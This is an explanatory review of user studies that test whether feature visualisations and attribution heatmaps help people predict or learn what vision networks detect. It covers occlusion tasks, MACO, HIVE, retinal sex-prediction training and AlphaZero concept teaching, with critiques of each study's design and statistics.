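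Someone who knows what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict how its response will change when part of an image is covered. Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether synthetic images let people do this. They covered part of a photograph in two ways and asked people which version the unit would respond to more.

### One photograph covered in two places

The participant sees nine reference images on one side of the screen and, on the other, a photograph that activates the unit strongly. Two copies of the photograph appear below it, each with a square covering a different area. In the example that Zimmermann and colleagues used to explain the task, the photograph shows a bird, a dog and some water, and the synthetic references have bird-like shapes. One square hides the bird and the other the dog, so the right answer is the copy that still shows the bird.

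Most real trials were harder. A program tried the square in every possible position and kept the two that produced the unit's lowest and highest activations. The square was 40% as wide as the photograph, and its colour was the average of the pixels it covered.

The experiment used 18 units of Inception-V1, two from each of nine layers. Five groups of 50 Mechanical Turk workers saw different references:

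- nine synthetic images made with the method of Olah and colleagues
- nine photographs that activate the unit strongly
- five such photographs and four synthetic images
- nine photographs, blurred except for the one square area that best preserves the unit's activation
- no references.

In total, 323 workers and two experts (the paper's first two authors) completed more than 12,000 trials. The main analysis uses 7,350 trials, from the experts and the 250 workers who passed all the quality checks.

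### Synthetic images had no advantage

Workers chose correctly 67% of the time with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with the other three kinds of reference, and 60% with no references. Guessing would give 50%. All four kinds of reference helped significantly, but none helped significantly more than another. Each score has a margin of error of three to five points, so synthetic images might still be slightly better or worse than photographs, but a large advantage is unlikely.

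Photographs had no advantage here either. In the simpler task of choosing between two different photographs, however, Mechanical Turk workers had scored 84% with photographs and 65% with synthetic images. Photographs therefore seem to help people more with recognising similar photographs than with finding the part that matters. This supports the worry about eyes and faces, but synthetic images did not solve the problem.

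People did no better with the blurred photographs, even though these references showed directly which area mattered in each photograph. This makes it harder to blame the synthetic images alone. Carelessness is not the main explanation either, because the experts who had designed the task scored only one to six points higher than the workers. Perhaps people could see what the references had in common but could not tell how much of it each square hid. No type of reference led to high scores, so it is hard to know how much of the difficulty comes from the visualisations and how much from the task.

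Results also varied between units. People did well with one unit in the eighth layer, which seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, but scored below chance on one in the second layer. For most units, they scored at or just above chance. They tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. When the effects are similar, as may happen if a texture fills the whole photograph, even a person who understands the unit could struggle to choose.

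### How far ordinary expectations go

People who saw no references must have reached 60% by using the photograph and their expectations about what matters in an image. The photograph is a useful clue because it is one of the 20 that activate the unit most. If a bird fills most of the photograph, the unit probably responds to something about the bird.

Zimmermann and colleagues measured the accuracy of several simple strategies that use no references. Always choosing the copy that shows more of the main object was right 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose square hides the more uniform area, such as plain sky. Choosing the copy that keeps the centre of the photograph visible was less accurate, as was choosing the one that keeps visible the area a program predicts people will look at most.

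The 63% for the main object probably understates what this strategy can do. It is the average of the individual scores of three of the researchers, who judged which square hid more of the main object. Their majority opinion scored 70%, higher than any group of workers. That figure includes random choices for the 58 photographs, out of 180, on which the three had no clear majority. If half of those choices were right, the strategy was right for about 80% of the other photographs. A pooled judgement has an advantage over individual workers, but the result shows how much of the task people could do without considering the unit.

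Ordinary expectations can therefore explain all of the 60% accuracy. With the references, people made only about seven fewer mistakes per 100 trials than the 40 they would otherwise make. These expectations are partly right about the network, because training it to label objects tends to make many of its units respond to objects rather than empty backgrounds.

The workers' choices suggest that they relied on such expectations even when they had references. Zimmermann and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when choices are identical and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance. Of the simple strategies tested, workers agreed most with the one based on where people look, although it was not the most accurate. Agreement between workers was modest, with no average above 0.40, and it was lower with synthetic images than with natural ones. If the synthetic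 images had clearly isolated a cause, people should have agreed more about which square hid it.

### Fixing the frequencies of the synthetic image

The method of Olah and colleagues produces synthetic images that are harder to interpret when the network is newer. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, link this to the images' frequencies. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad, low-frequency ones that produce large light and dark areas to narrow, high-frequency ones that produce fine detail. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its peaks). In the synthetic images for a vision transformer, the narrow waves were far stronger than they are in photographs.

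Their method, MACO, sets every magnitude to its average over the ImageNet photographs and searches only for the best phases:

φ* = argmax_φ E_τ [ a( τ( F⁻¹( r e^{iφ} ) ) ) ]

Here r is the fixed list of magnitudes, φ is the list of phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. The random change τ crops the image and adds noise, a is the unit's activation, and E_τ is the average over many such changes. Fel and colleagues fix the magnitudes rather than the phases because people recognise objects mainly by phase. The search cannot fill the image with fine noise, and it uses no penalty, so the researchers have no penalty weight to choose. An optional mask makes parts of the image transparent if they mattered little during the search.

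In September 2023, Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people for a version of the covering task. Each participant saw either images made with Olah and colleagues' method, MACO images with the mask, MACO images without it, or no reference images. The 57 trials covered 19 ImageNet categories in each of three networks: VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The researchers excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance from the analysis.

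Fel and colleagues published the accuracies only as a chart, but they also reported differences in log-odds, which I converted to the odds ratios in the table. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, so 60% accuracy means odds of 1.5. The last column shows the accuracy each ratio would imply if people without references had scored 60%, as they did in 2021.

| References | Odds compared with no references | Accuracy if the score without references were 60% |
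|---|---|---|
| Method of Olah and colleagues | 1.3 times | 66% |
| MACO with mask | 2.0 times | 75% |
| MACO without mask | 2.5 times | 79% |

People did significantly better, in the statistical sense, with either MACO version than with the older method or no references. The difference between the older method and no references was not significant, and Fel and colleagues conclude that the older method does not help people understand deeper networks. But the rise from 60% to 67% in the 2021 study also multiplied the odds by about 1.3. The two studies' results for the older method are therefore close, and it seems to give a small benefit that was not statistically significant in the 2023 study.

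### Why the MACO result does not settle the claim

The larger benefit from MACO was found with an easier kind of unit. All the units tested were in the output layer, where each stands for a category such as peacock, broccoli or computer mouse. A participant who recognises a peacock in the references can choose the copy in which the peacock is more visible, and the word "peacock" might have helped just as much. MACO's images do make categories easier to identify, at least for other networks. Six other classifiers gave the intended label to between 82% and 97% of the images MACO made for a ResNet, compared with 20% to 64% for the older method.

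The study also had no group that saw photographs as references, so it shows that MACO's images help people more than the older ones do, but not that they isolate causes better than photographs do.

Ordinary expectations were an even bigger problem with categories than with inner units. Fel and colleagues first placed the squares as in the 2021 experiment. In a pilot with 42 people, those who had no references still chose correctly 83% of the time, because one square often covered only background. For the main study, they kept the square that lowered the activation most, but moved the other to a different object or to another part of the same object. Knowing the category was enough when the squares covered different objects, so participants had to know which part mattered only when both covered the same one. Separate scores for these same-object trials would be better evidence of causal understanding.

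People did worse on trials about the vision transformer than on those about the other two networks, and Fel and colleagues call the transformer the hardest to interpret. However, they modelled this difference as the same in every group, including the people who saw no references. Letting it vary between groups did not improve the model enough to justify the added complexity. The pairs of covered photographs may therefore have been harder to judge for the transformer, regardless of the visualisations.

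### Whether a square is a fair intervention

Covering part of a photograph removes what was there, but it also adds a plain square with straight edges. Filling the square with the average colour makes it less conspicuous than grey would, but few photographs contain anything like it. A unit that detects edges or flat surfaces might respond to the square itself, and people would not learn this from references that show the unit's usual patterns.

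Zimmermann and colleagues checked how much the squares disturbed the network. For 97.8% of the images they tested, at least one of the network's five most likely labels stayed in the top five after covering, so the squares rarely disrupted its classifications completely. But a unit in an early layer could respond strongly to a square without affecting the final labels, so the check does not show that each unit's activation changed only because of what the square hid.

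The size of the square is a more serious limitation for the claim about eyes and faces. A square 40% as wide as the photograph will often cover much of a dog's face along with its eyes. The right answer would then be the same whether the unit detects eyes or faces, so knowing which it detects wouldn't help a participant. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed size and shape limit how precisely a square can cover the part that matters. Their experiment is good evidence that synthetic images don't help people find the important region more than photographs do, but it is weaker evidence about finer distinctions.

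Covering part of an image can also raise a unit's activation. *What is Missing?* (2026) studies units that respond when a concept is absent from an image. The program in the 2021 experiment chose the square that left the activation highest, so it may sometimes have covered something that lowers the unit's activation. The references were all images that activate the unit strongly, so participants had little chance of working this out.

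*What is Missing?* describes activation maximisation as an intervention that replaces the whole input. In this sense, a synthetic image does show a cause, because presenting it to the network makes the unit respond. But participants have to predict the effect of a small change to a photograph, and an image that differs from the photograph everywhere may not help them do that. The altered photographs in *Feature Accentuation* are closer to this kind of change, but the paper did not ask people to predict the effects of changes.

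### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) try to make synthetic images more realistic and more specific. They search for an image whose activations in earlier layers are distributed like those of photographs that activate a given unit, rather than for one that maximises the unit's activation. On its own, this would also copy whatever appears alongside the thing the unit responds to, such as the grass behind an animal. They therefore weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit's response.

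Görgün and colleagues ran a user study based on the protocol of Fel and colleagues and report that people did best with VITAL. In another study, 58 participants rated how well synthetic images of inner units matched the parts of photographs that activate those units most. VITAL received far more high ratings than MACO. But VITAL is designed to imitate such photographs, so a close resemblance is weak evidence that its images isolate what causes the units to activate.

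The pointing task of Colin and colleagues also comes close to a causal question. It scores each click with RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of an image to find the areas whose visibility goes with a strong response. A participant who clicks in the right place has in effect predicted where covering the image would weaken the response. However, the references included heatmaps showing where the feature is active, so the scores do not isolate what the synthetic image contributed. As of 2026, no study appears to have repeated the 2021 comparison between synthetic and natural references on inner units with smaller squares or a pointing task.

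## People taught with a network's explanations and tested without them

In a typical reference design, the reference images stay on the screen while people answer, so they don't have to learn anything lasting. In a teaching experiment, people study images with explanations of how a network classifies them, then classify new images that have no explanations. If they do better than people who studied the same images without explanations, they have learned something from the explanations that they can apply to new images.

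These experiments need a comparison group because teaching nearly always includes labelled examples. Someone who sees 20 butterflies with their names will get better at naming butterflies whether or not a heatmap marks the wings.

### The missing direct test

The most direct experiment would use categories unfamiliar to people, such as two families of leaves. One group would see only synthetic images, made by maximising a network's output for each family, and then sort photographs of real leaves. Other groups would study labelled photographs, or synthetic images of unrelated categories. The categories Fel and colleagues used, such as peacock, are too familiar for this.

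Nobody appears to have published such an experiment by 2026, although a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. The closest experiments use attribution maps instead of synthetic images and show them with labelled photographs, so people always learn from the photographs as well.

### Heatmaps as feedback

Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, taught Mechanical Turk workers three sets of categories:

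- five species of butterfly, three of which are easy to confuse
- three conditions of the retina (normal, macular edema and subretinal fluid), in cross-sectional scans
- three handwritten Chinese characters, meaning grass, mound and stem.

Each worker saw 20 teaching images, one at a time, and chose a category for each. The feedback was either the correct label alone or the label with a heatmap, which alternated with the image every half second. The worker then classified 20 new images without feedback.

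The heatmaps came from a ResNet-18 trained on the same categories. For position j in the image, the value is

e(j) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(j) + b

where fₖ(j) is the activation of channel k of the last convolutional layer at that position, wₖ is the weight that the classifier gives this channel when scoring the correct category, and b is a constant. On a Viceroy butterfly, for example, the heatmap highlighted a band on the wing that naturalists also use to identify the species.

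### A model of the learner

Mac Aodha and colleagues also tested whether a program could choose better teaching images. They started from an existing algorithm called STRICT, which assumes that a learner holds one rule at a time from a fixed set, here 100 simple classifiers. The learner keeps the rule while it gives the right answer. When it fails, the learner switches to another at random, favouring rules that have done well so far. Each time a rule gets a teaching image wrong, STRICT multiplies its probability by

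1 / (1 + exp(−α h(x) y))

Here h(x) is the rule's score for the image, and y is 1 if the image belongs to the category and −1 if it does not. α, which was 0.5, sets how consistently the learner follows a rule. If a rule gives a score of 2 to an image outside the category, the rule's probability falls to about 27% of what it was, before rescaling.

The new algorithm, EXPLAIN, adds two more factors of the same form. One is smaller when the heatmap is clear, and the other is smaller when the image is typical of its category. Smaller factors eliminate wrong rules faster. A heatmap counts as clear if most of its values are close to 0 or 1. EXPLAIN builds the lesson one image at a time, always adding the image with the largest predicted reduction in the learner's errors.

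The model only chooses the images. The experiment did not test whether people really learn by switching between rules in this way.

### Accuracy with and without heatmaps

About 40 workers took part for each combination of teaching method and set of categories. The table gives their mean accuracy on the new images.

| Categories | Chance | Random images, labels only | Random images, heatmaps | STRICT images, labels only | EXPLAIN images, heatmaps |
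|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 20% | 65.2% | 67.3% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Retinal scans | 33% | 51.1% | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| Chinese characters | 33% | 47.1% | 58.9% | 51.9% | 46.4% |

The two groups with random images had the same amount of practice, so the difference between their scores is the best measure of what the heatmaps contributed. It was about two points for butterflies and about 12 for retinal scans and characters. The paper gives no margins of error. If workers' scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, each difference would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the two larger gains are probably real and the smaller one could easily be due to chance.

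The butterfly scores are also less impressive than they look, because two of the five species are easy to tell from the rest. Someone who learned only those two and guessed among the other three would score about 60%, so most workers probably learned little about the difficult species, with or without heatmaps.

For the retinal scans, choosing better examples helped about as much as adding heatmaps. Workers who saw labels but no heatmaps scored 51.1% after training on random images and 64.6% after training on images that STRICT chose. However, STRICT and EXPLAIN each showed every worker the same sequence, so their scores depend partly on how good that sequence was.

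With the Chinese characters, the fourth image EXPLAIN chose showed the same character as the third but looked very different, and most workers got it wrong. Workers taught with this sequence later did poorly on the character for grass. Mac Aodha and colleagues then replaced the network's measure of similarity with one based on people's judgements, and rated the clarity of the heatmaps by hand. Accuracy with EXPLAIN rose to 65.4%, compared with 53.1% for STRICT using the same measure. This supports their diagnosis, but it is weaker evidence than the original comparison because they made the changes after seeing the failure.

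The heatmaps may have helped just by directing attention. A worker who looks at the right part of a wing can notice the white spots there without learning anything about the network, and a circle drawn by a naturalist might have worked just as well. The flickering display may also have kept people more alert. The experiment could not test these possibilities because it had no group that saw uninformative heatmaps or regions marked by experts. It also scored workers on the true category, not the network's label, so it measured how well a network's heatmaps can teach people the categories rather than how well people understood the network.

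### Learning to predict a network's label

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) counted the network's label as the right answer and included a group that saw uninformative heatmaps. They recruited 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks, with roughly 30 for each type of explanation within each task. Every task had two categories, so chance accuracy was 50%.

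Each participant studied five images with the network's labels, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted the network's labels for seven new images. They did this three times, with five more training images each time. The test images never had heatmaps, because a heatmap can reveal the network's answer without explaining it. Participants could look back at the training examples during the test, so the experiment measured whether they could apply the examples to new images rather than remember them.

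The tasks represented three reasons for wanting an explanation:

- **Finding a bias.** The network sorted photographs of huskies and wolves mainly by the background, such as snow or grass. It was wrong about half of the images that participants saw, so someone who simply named the animal would match it only half the time.
- **Learning an expert strategy.** The network distinguished two families of leaves that people cannot separate by overall shape. Someone has to look at details such as the veins or the edge of the leaf.
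- **Understanding errors.** A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labelled photographs as kit fox or red fox. Half of its labels in the experiment were wrong.

Colin and colleagues define the utility of an explanation after K training images as

Utility-K = P(match after training with explanations) / P(match after training without explanations)

A match means that the participant correctly predicts the network's label. A utility of 1 means that the explanations made no difference, and the overall utility combines the three sessions. The next table shows the average accuracy over those sessions, calculated from the published scores, with the overall utility in brackets.

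| Shown with the training images | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Uninformative heatmap | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
| Saliency | 65.6% (1.06) | 84.8% (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% (1.06) | 79.6% (1.05) | 56.7% (0.95) |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% (1.15) | 83.4% (1.11) | 58.7% (0.98) |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% (1.20) | 85.0% (1.13) | 55.6% (0.93) |
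| Occlusion | 74.9% (1.22) | 82.6% (1.10) | 55.4% (0.92) |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% (1.34) | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |

The uninformative heatmap marked parts of the image that tend to catch the eye, without using the network. It did not help significantly in any of the tasks, so having something extra to look at does not explain the gains from the real heatmaps.

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. Saliency, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did so with the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes. Only SmoothGrad helped in two tasks, so a method's success in one task does not reliably predict how useful it will be in another.

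### How much came from practice

Explanations improved people's accuracy at telling huskies from wolves far more than ten extra labelled examples did. People taught without heatmaps scored 55.7% after five examples and 62.9% after 15, while those taught with Grad-CAM heatmaps scored 77.6% after five.

For the leaves, people without heatmaps partly caught up with practice. They improved from 70.1% to 78.6%, while those with saliency maps started at 83.2% and finished at 82.4%, so the advantage shrank from 13 points to about four. With SmoothGrad, it shrank from 13 to eight. People seem to have learned early from the heatmaps which part of a leaf to examine, and some of those without heatmaps seem to have found it themselves. Longer training would show whether any advantage lasts, although more examples do not always help much, as the levelling off with Parikh and Zitnick's heat maps suggests.

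Practice did not help with the foxes either. People without heatmaps scored 58.8% after the first session and 58.8% after the third.

### Knowing where to look but not what to see

Colin and colleagues considered three possible reasons why heatmaps failed for the foxes. One was that the heatmaps were inaccurate, but a standard measure of how well they identify the pixels that matter to the network did not explain the failure. If anything, the methods that scored best on this measure were less useful to people. Another was that the heatmaps were too complicated, but their complexity, estimated by how much JPEG compression shrank them, did not explain the failure either.

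The third possibility was that a heatmap shows where the network finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. The location is enough if the answer is obvious once people know where to look. For example, a heatmap that covers the snow behind a husky makes the rule almost obvious, but if it covers a fox's ears, people still can't tell whether the network responds to their width, their colour or how pointed they are.

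Colin and colleagues tested this by using LPIPS to measure how similar the highlighted parts of images from the two categories looked. The more similar these parts were, the less the heatmaps helped. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three pairs of categories, which also differed in many other ways. Among the foxes, unlike the other animals and the leaves, half of the examples were mistakes by a generally accurate network. This difference is especially important because such mistakes may have many unrelated causes. If no simple rule connected them, no explanation of individual images could have taught people to predict the rest.

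Unlike the heatmaps, a synthetic image should in principle show the shape or texture that the network responds to. Colin and colleagues write that their procedure could also test feature visualisations, but they tested only attribution maps. Using the procedure with unfamiliar categories such as the leaves, and with synthetic images as the only training material, would provide the missing direct test of whether people can classify from feature visualisations.

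Counterfactual explanations show how an image would have to change for the network to label it differently. Colin and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people had to identify the features that biased a network's predictions. The study used artificial images, so the researchers knew which features these were. People did no better with counterfactual or concept-based explanations than with no explanation.

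### Explanations of wrong answers

Mac Aodha and colleagues could make sure every heatmap explained a correct label because they already knew the answers. When a network has learned something that people don't know, learners may have to work out for themselves when its answers are wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people do this. Its participants could see the explanations throughout, so they did not have to learn a rule and apply it later.

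Kim and colleagues tested four explanation methods in 19 small studies, each with 50 Mechanical Turk workers. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of an image with patches of training photographs that the network treats as typical of a category. Most studies used photographs of birds from 200 species and left out the species names so that workers could not rely on prior knowledge.

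In one task, workers saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. The table shows how often they judged it right.

| Method and images | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
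| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

Workers believed most of the wrong predictions, and with some methods they believed them almost as often as the right ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence as supporting what one already believes. But the workers may simply have assumed that the network was usually right. Kim and colleagues did not include a group without explanations, reasoning that it would have had no relevant information to judge by. The results therefore show that the explanations were poor at revealing errors, but not that they increased people's trust.

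The other main task reduced this problem by showing workers four predictions for the same image, each with its explanation, and asking them to choose the correct one. Guessing would give 25%. With Grad-CAM on bird images, workers chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong. When asked instead which of the four the network had predicted, they were right 53.6% of the time for its wrong predictions. So workers got some idea of the network's answer from the heatmaps, but little sign of whether it was correct.

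Workers also overestimated how well they had done. On a scale where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good, they rated their understanding 3.8 on average after the task and 3.5 after seeing their scores. So a learner who feels that an explanation makes sense may still have learned a network's mistake.

### Telling a man's eye from a woman's

Ophthalmologists often examine photographs of the back of the eye, but they cannot tell a patient's sex from them. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs* (2021) reports a neural network that was right 86.5% of the time on photographs from the collection used to train it, and 78.6% on photographs from another hospital. People who learn to do this task must be using something they did not know before.

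Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out what a network detects when it classifies photographs of eyes as male or female, and then to teach people to detect the same thing. They trained a VGG16 network on 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes. They then made attribution maps and used activation maximisation to change photographs so that the network rated them as more male or more female.

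The "male" images gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels. The optic disc, the bright spot where the nerve leaves the eye, became sharper and stood out more in the "male" images and faded in the "female" ones. The researchers used these pictures to form 14 hypotheses about measurable differences, such as a larger disc or more vessel branches.

The researchers tested all 14 hypotheses from the pictures on 100 new photographs, and nine showed a significant difference in the expected direction. They tested those nine on another 400 photographs, and five held up. In male eyes, the vessels had more branches, more junctions and a greater total length, and they covered more of the upper part of the retina on the side nearer the temple. The area just around the optic disc was also darker.

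These five are not independent, since a longer network of vessels usually has more branches and junctions too. None of the three hypotheses about the size, brightness and sharpness of the disc passed both tests, although a more prominent disc was one of the two most consistent patterns in the synthetic images. The network may use the disc in a way the measurements missed, or the images may have been misleading. Delavari and colleagues had also chosen the activation maximisation settings that made the images look most interpretable. Without the tests on new photographs, they might have taught people several differences that do not exist.

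### What the training achieved

The researchers then trained 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such photographs. The training took about 15 minutes. Everyone saw a short presentation that described and illustrated the differences, then practised on 50 pairs of photographs with feedback. Before and after the training, they took a test of 100 pairs without feedback, choosing the male eye in each pair.

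| Group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 26 ophthalmologists | 51.6% | about 66% |
| 31 non-experts | 52.0% | about 66% |

Scores before training did not differ significantly from the 50% expected by guessing. Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) gives the approximate score after training. The ophthalmologists improved significantly (p < 0.001), but their medical experience does not seem to have helped them learn the skill.

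Because everyone had both the presentation and the practice, the experiment cannot cleanly separate their effects. But the practice scores suggest that the presentation had already taught the ophthalmologists much of what they needed. They averaged 74% over the 50 practice pairs. If they had started at 50% and improved steadily through feedback alone, they would have had to reach about 99% by the end, which is hard to believe given that they then scored only 66% in the test. The practice pairs may also have shown the differences unusually clearly. A group given only the 50 pairs with feedback would have shown how much people learn from practice alone.

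People's scores can be compared directly with a network's area under the ROC curve, or AUC, a common measure of classifier performance. Here, AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher "male" score to a randomly chosen male eye than to a randomly chosen female one, which is the same comparison the participants made. The network of Delavari and colleagues had an AUC of 0.66 on one set of photographs and 0.73 on another. If the participants' test pairs were about as difficult, 15 minutes of training brought people close to the level of the network that had inspired the lesson.

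But that network was trained on only a few thousand photographs. The network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs* was trained on 84,743 and reached an AUC of 0.93. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) lists an AUC of 0.97 for a network trained on about 1.8 million. People's improvement over guessing was therefore a little more than a third of the 0.93 network's, and most of what the better networks detect remains unexplained.

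People also may not have learned the network's own method. The five differences exist in the photographs, but Delavari and colleagues did not show that the network uses them. Such differences might also have been found without the visualisations. Delavari and colleagues describe an earlier study that compared about 40 clinical measurements between men and women and classified 77.9% of eyes correctly by combining the ones that differed. They point out that the study did not correct for testing so many measurements at once, so some of the differences it found may be false positives.

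The researchers, rather than the participants, interpreted the synthetic images. In line with the advice of Geirhos and colleagues, they then replaced the images with descriptions that they had checked. The result is good evidence that the whole process can teach people something new, but it provides no evidence that people could have learned it directly from the visualisations.

### Chess positions chosen from AlphaZero's concepts

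The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract concepts from it that even the best players do not know. They represented each concept as a vector in the space of the network's activations, much as other researchers represent a visual feature.

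They kept a concept only if it contained something not already present in human games and could be taught. To test whether it could be taught, they trained another network on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether that network learned more than it did from random positions.

They then taught the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied positions with AlphaZero's solutions, and then took another test. All four did better on the second test than on the first. In the journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and present it as a proof of concept.

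All four grandmasters did better the second time, but with so few people this is weak evidence that they improved for any reason other than luck. If each had been equally likely to do better or worse, all four would have done better one time in 16. There was also no comparison group, so they may have improved because they had got used to the type of puzzle, or had noticed that AlphaZero often prefers moves that people would reject.

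The design makes it especially hard to separate explanation from practice, because the explanation consisted of solved examples. The grandmasters never saw the vector. It only determined which positions they studied, just as a unit determines which photographs people see when natural images serve as references. A fair comparison would give other grandmasters the same number of AlphaZero's solutions to positions chosen at random. Schut and colleagues made this comparison for the network they used as a student, but not for the grandmasters.
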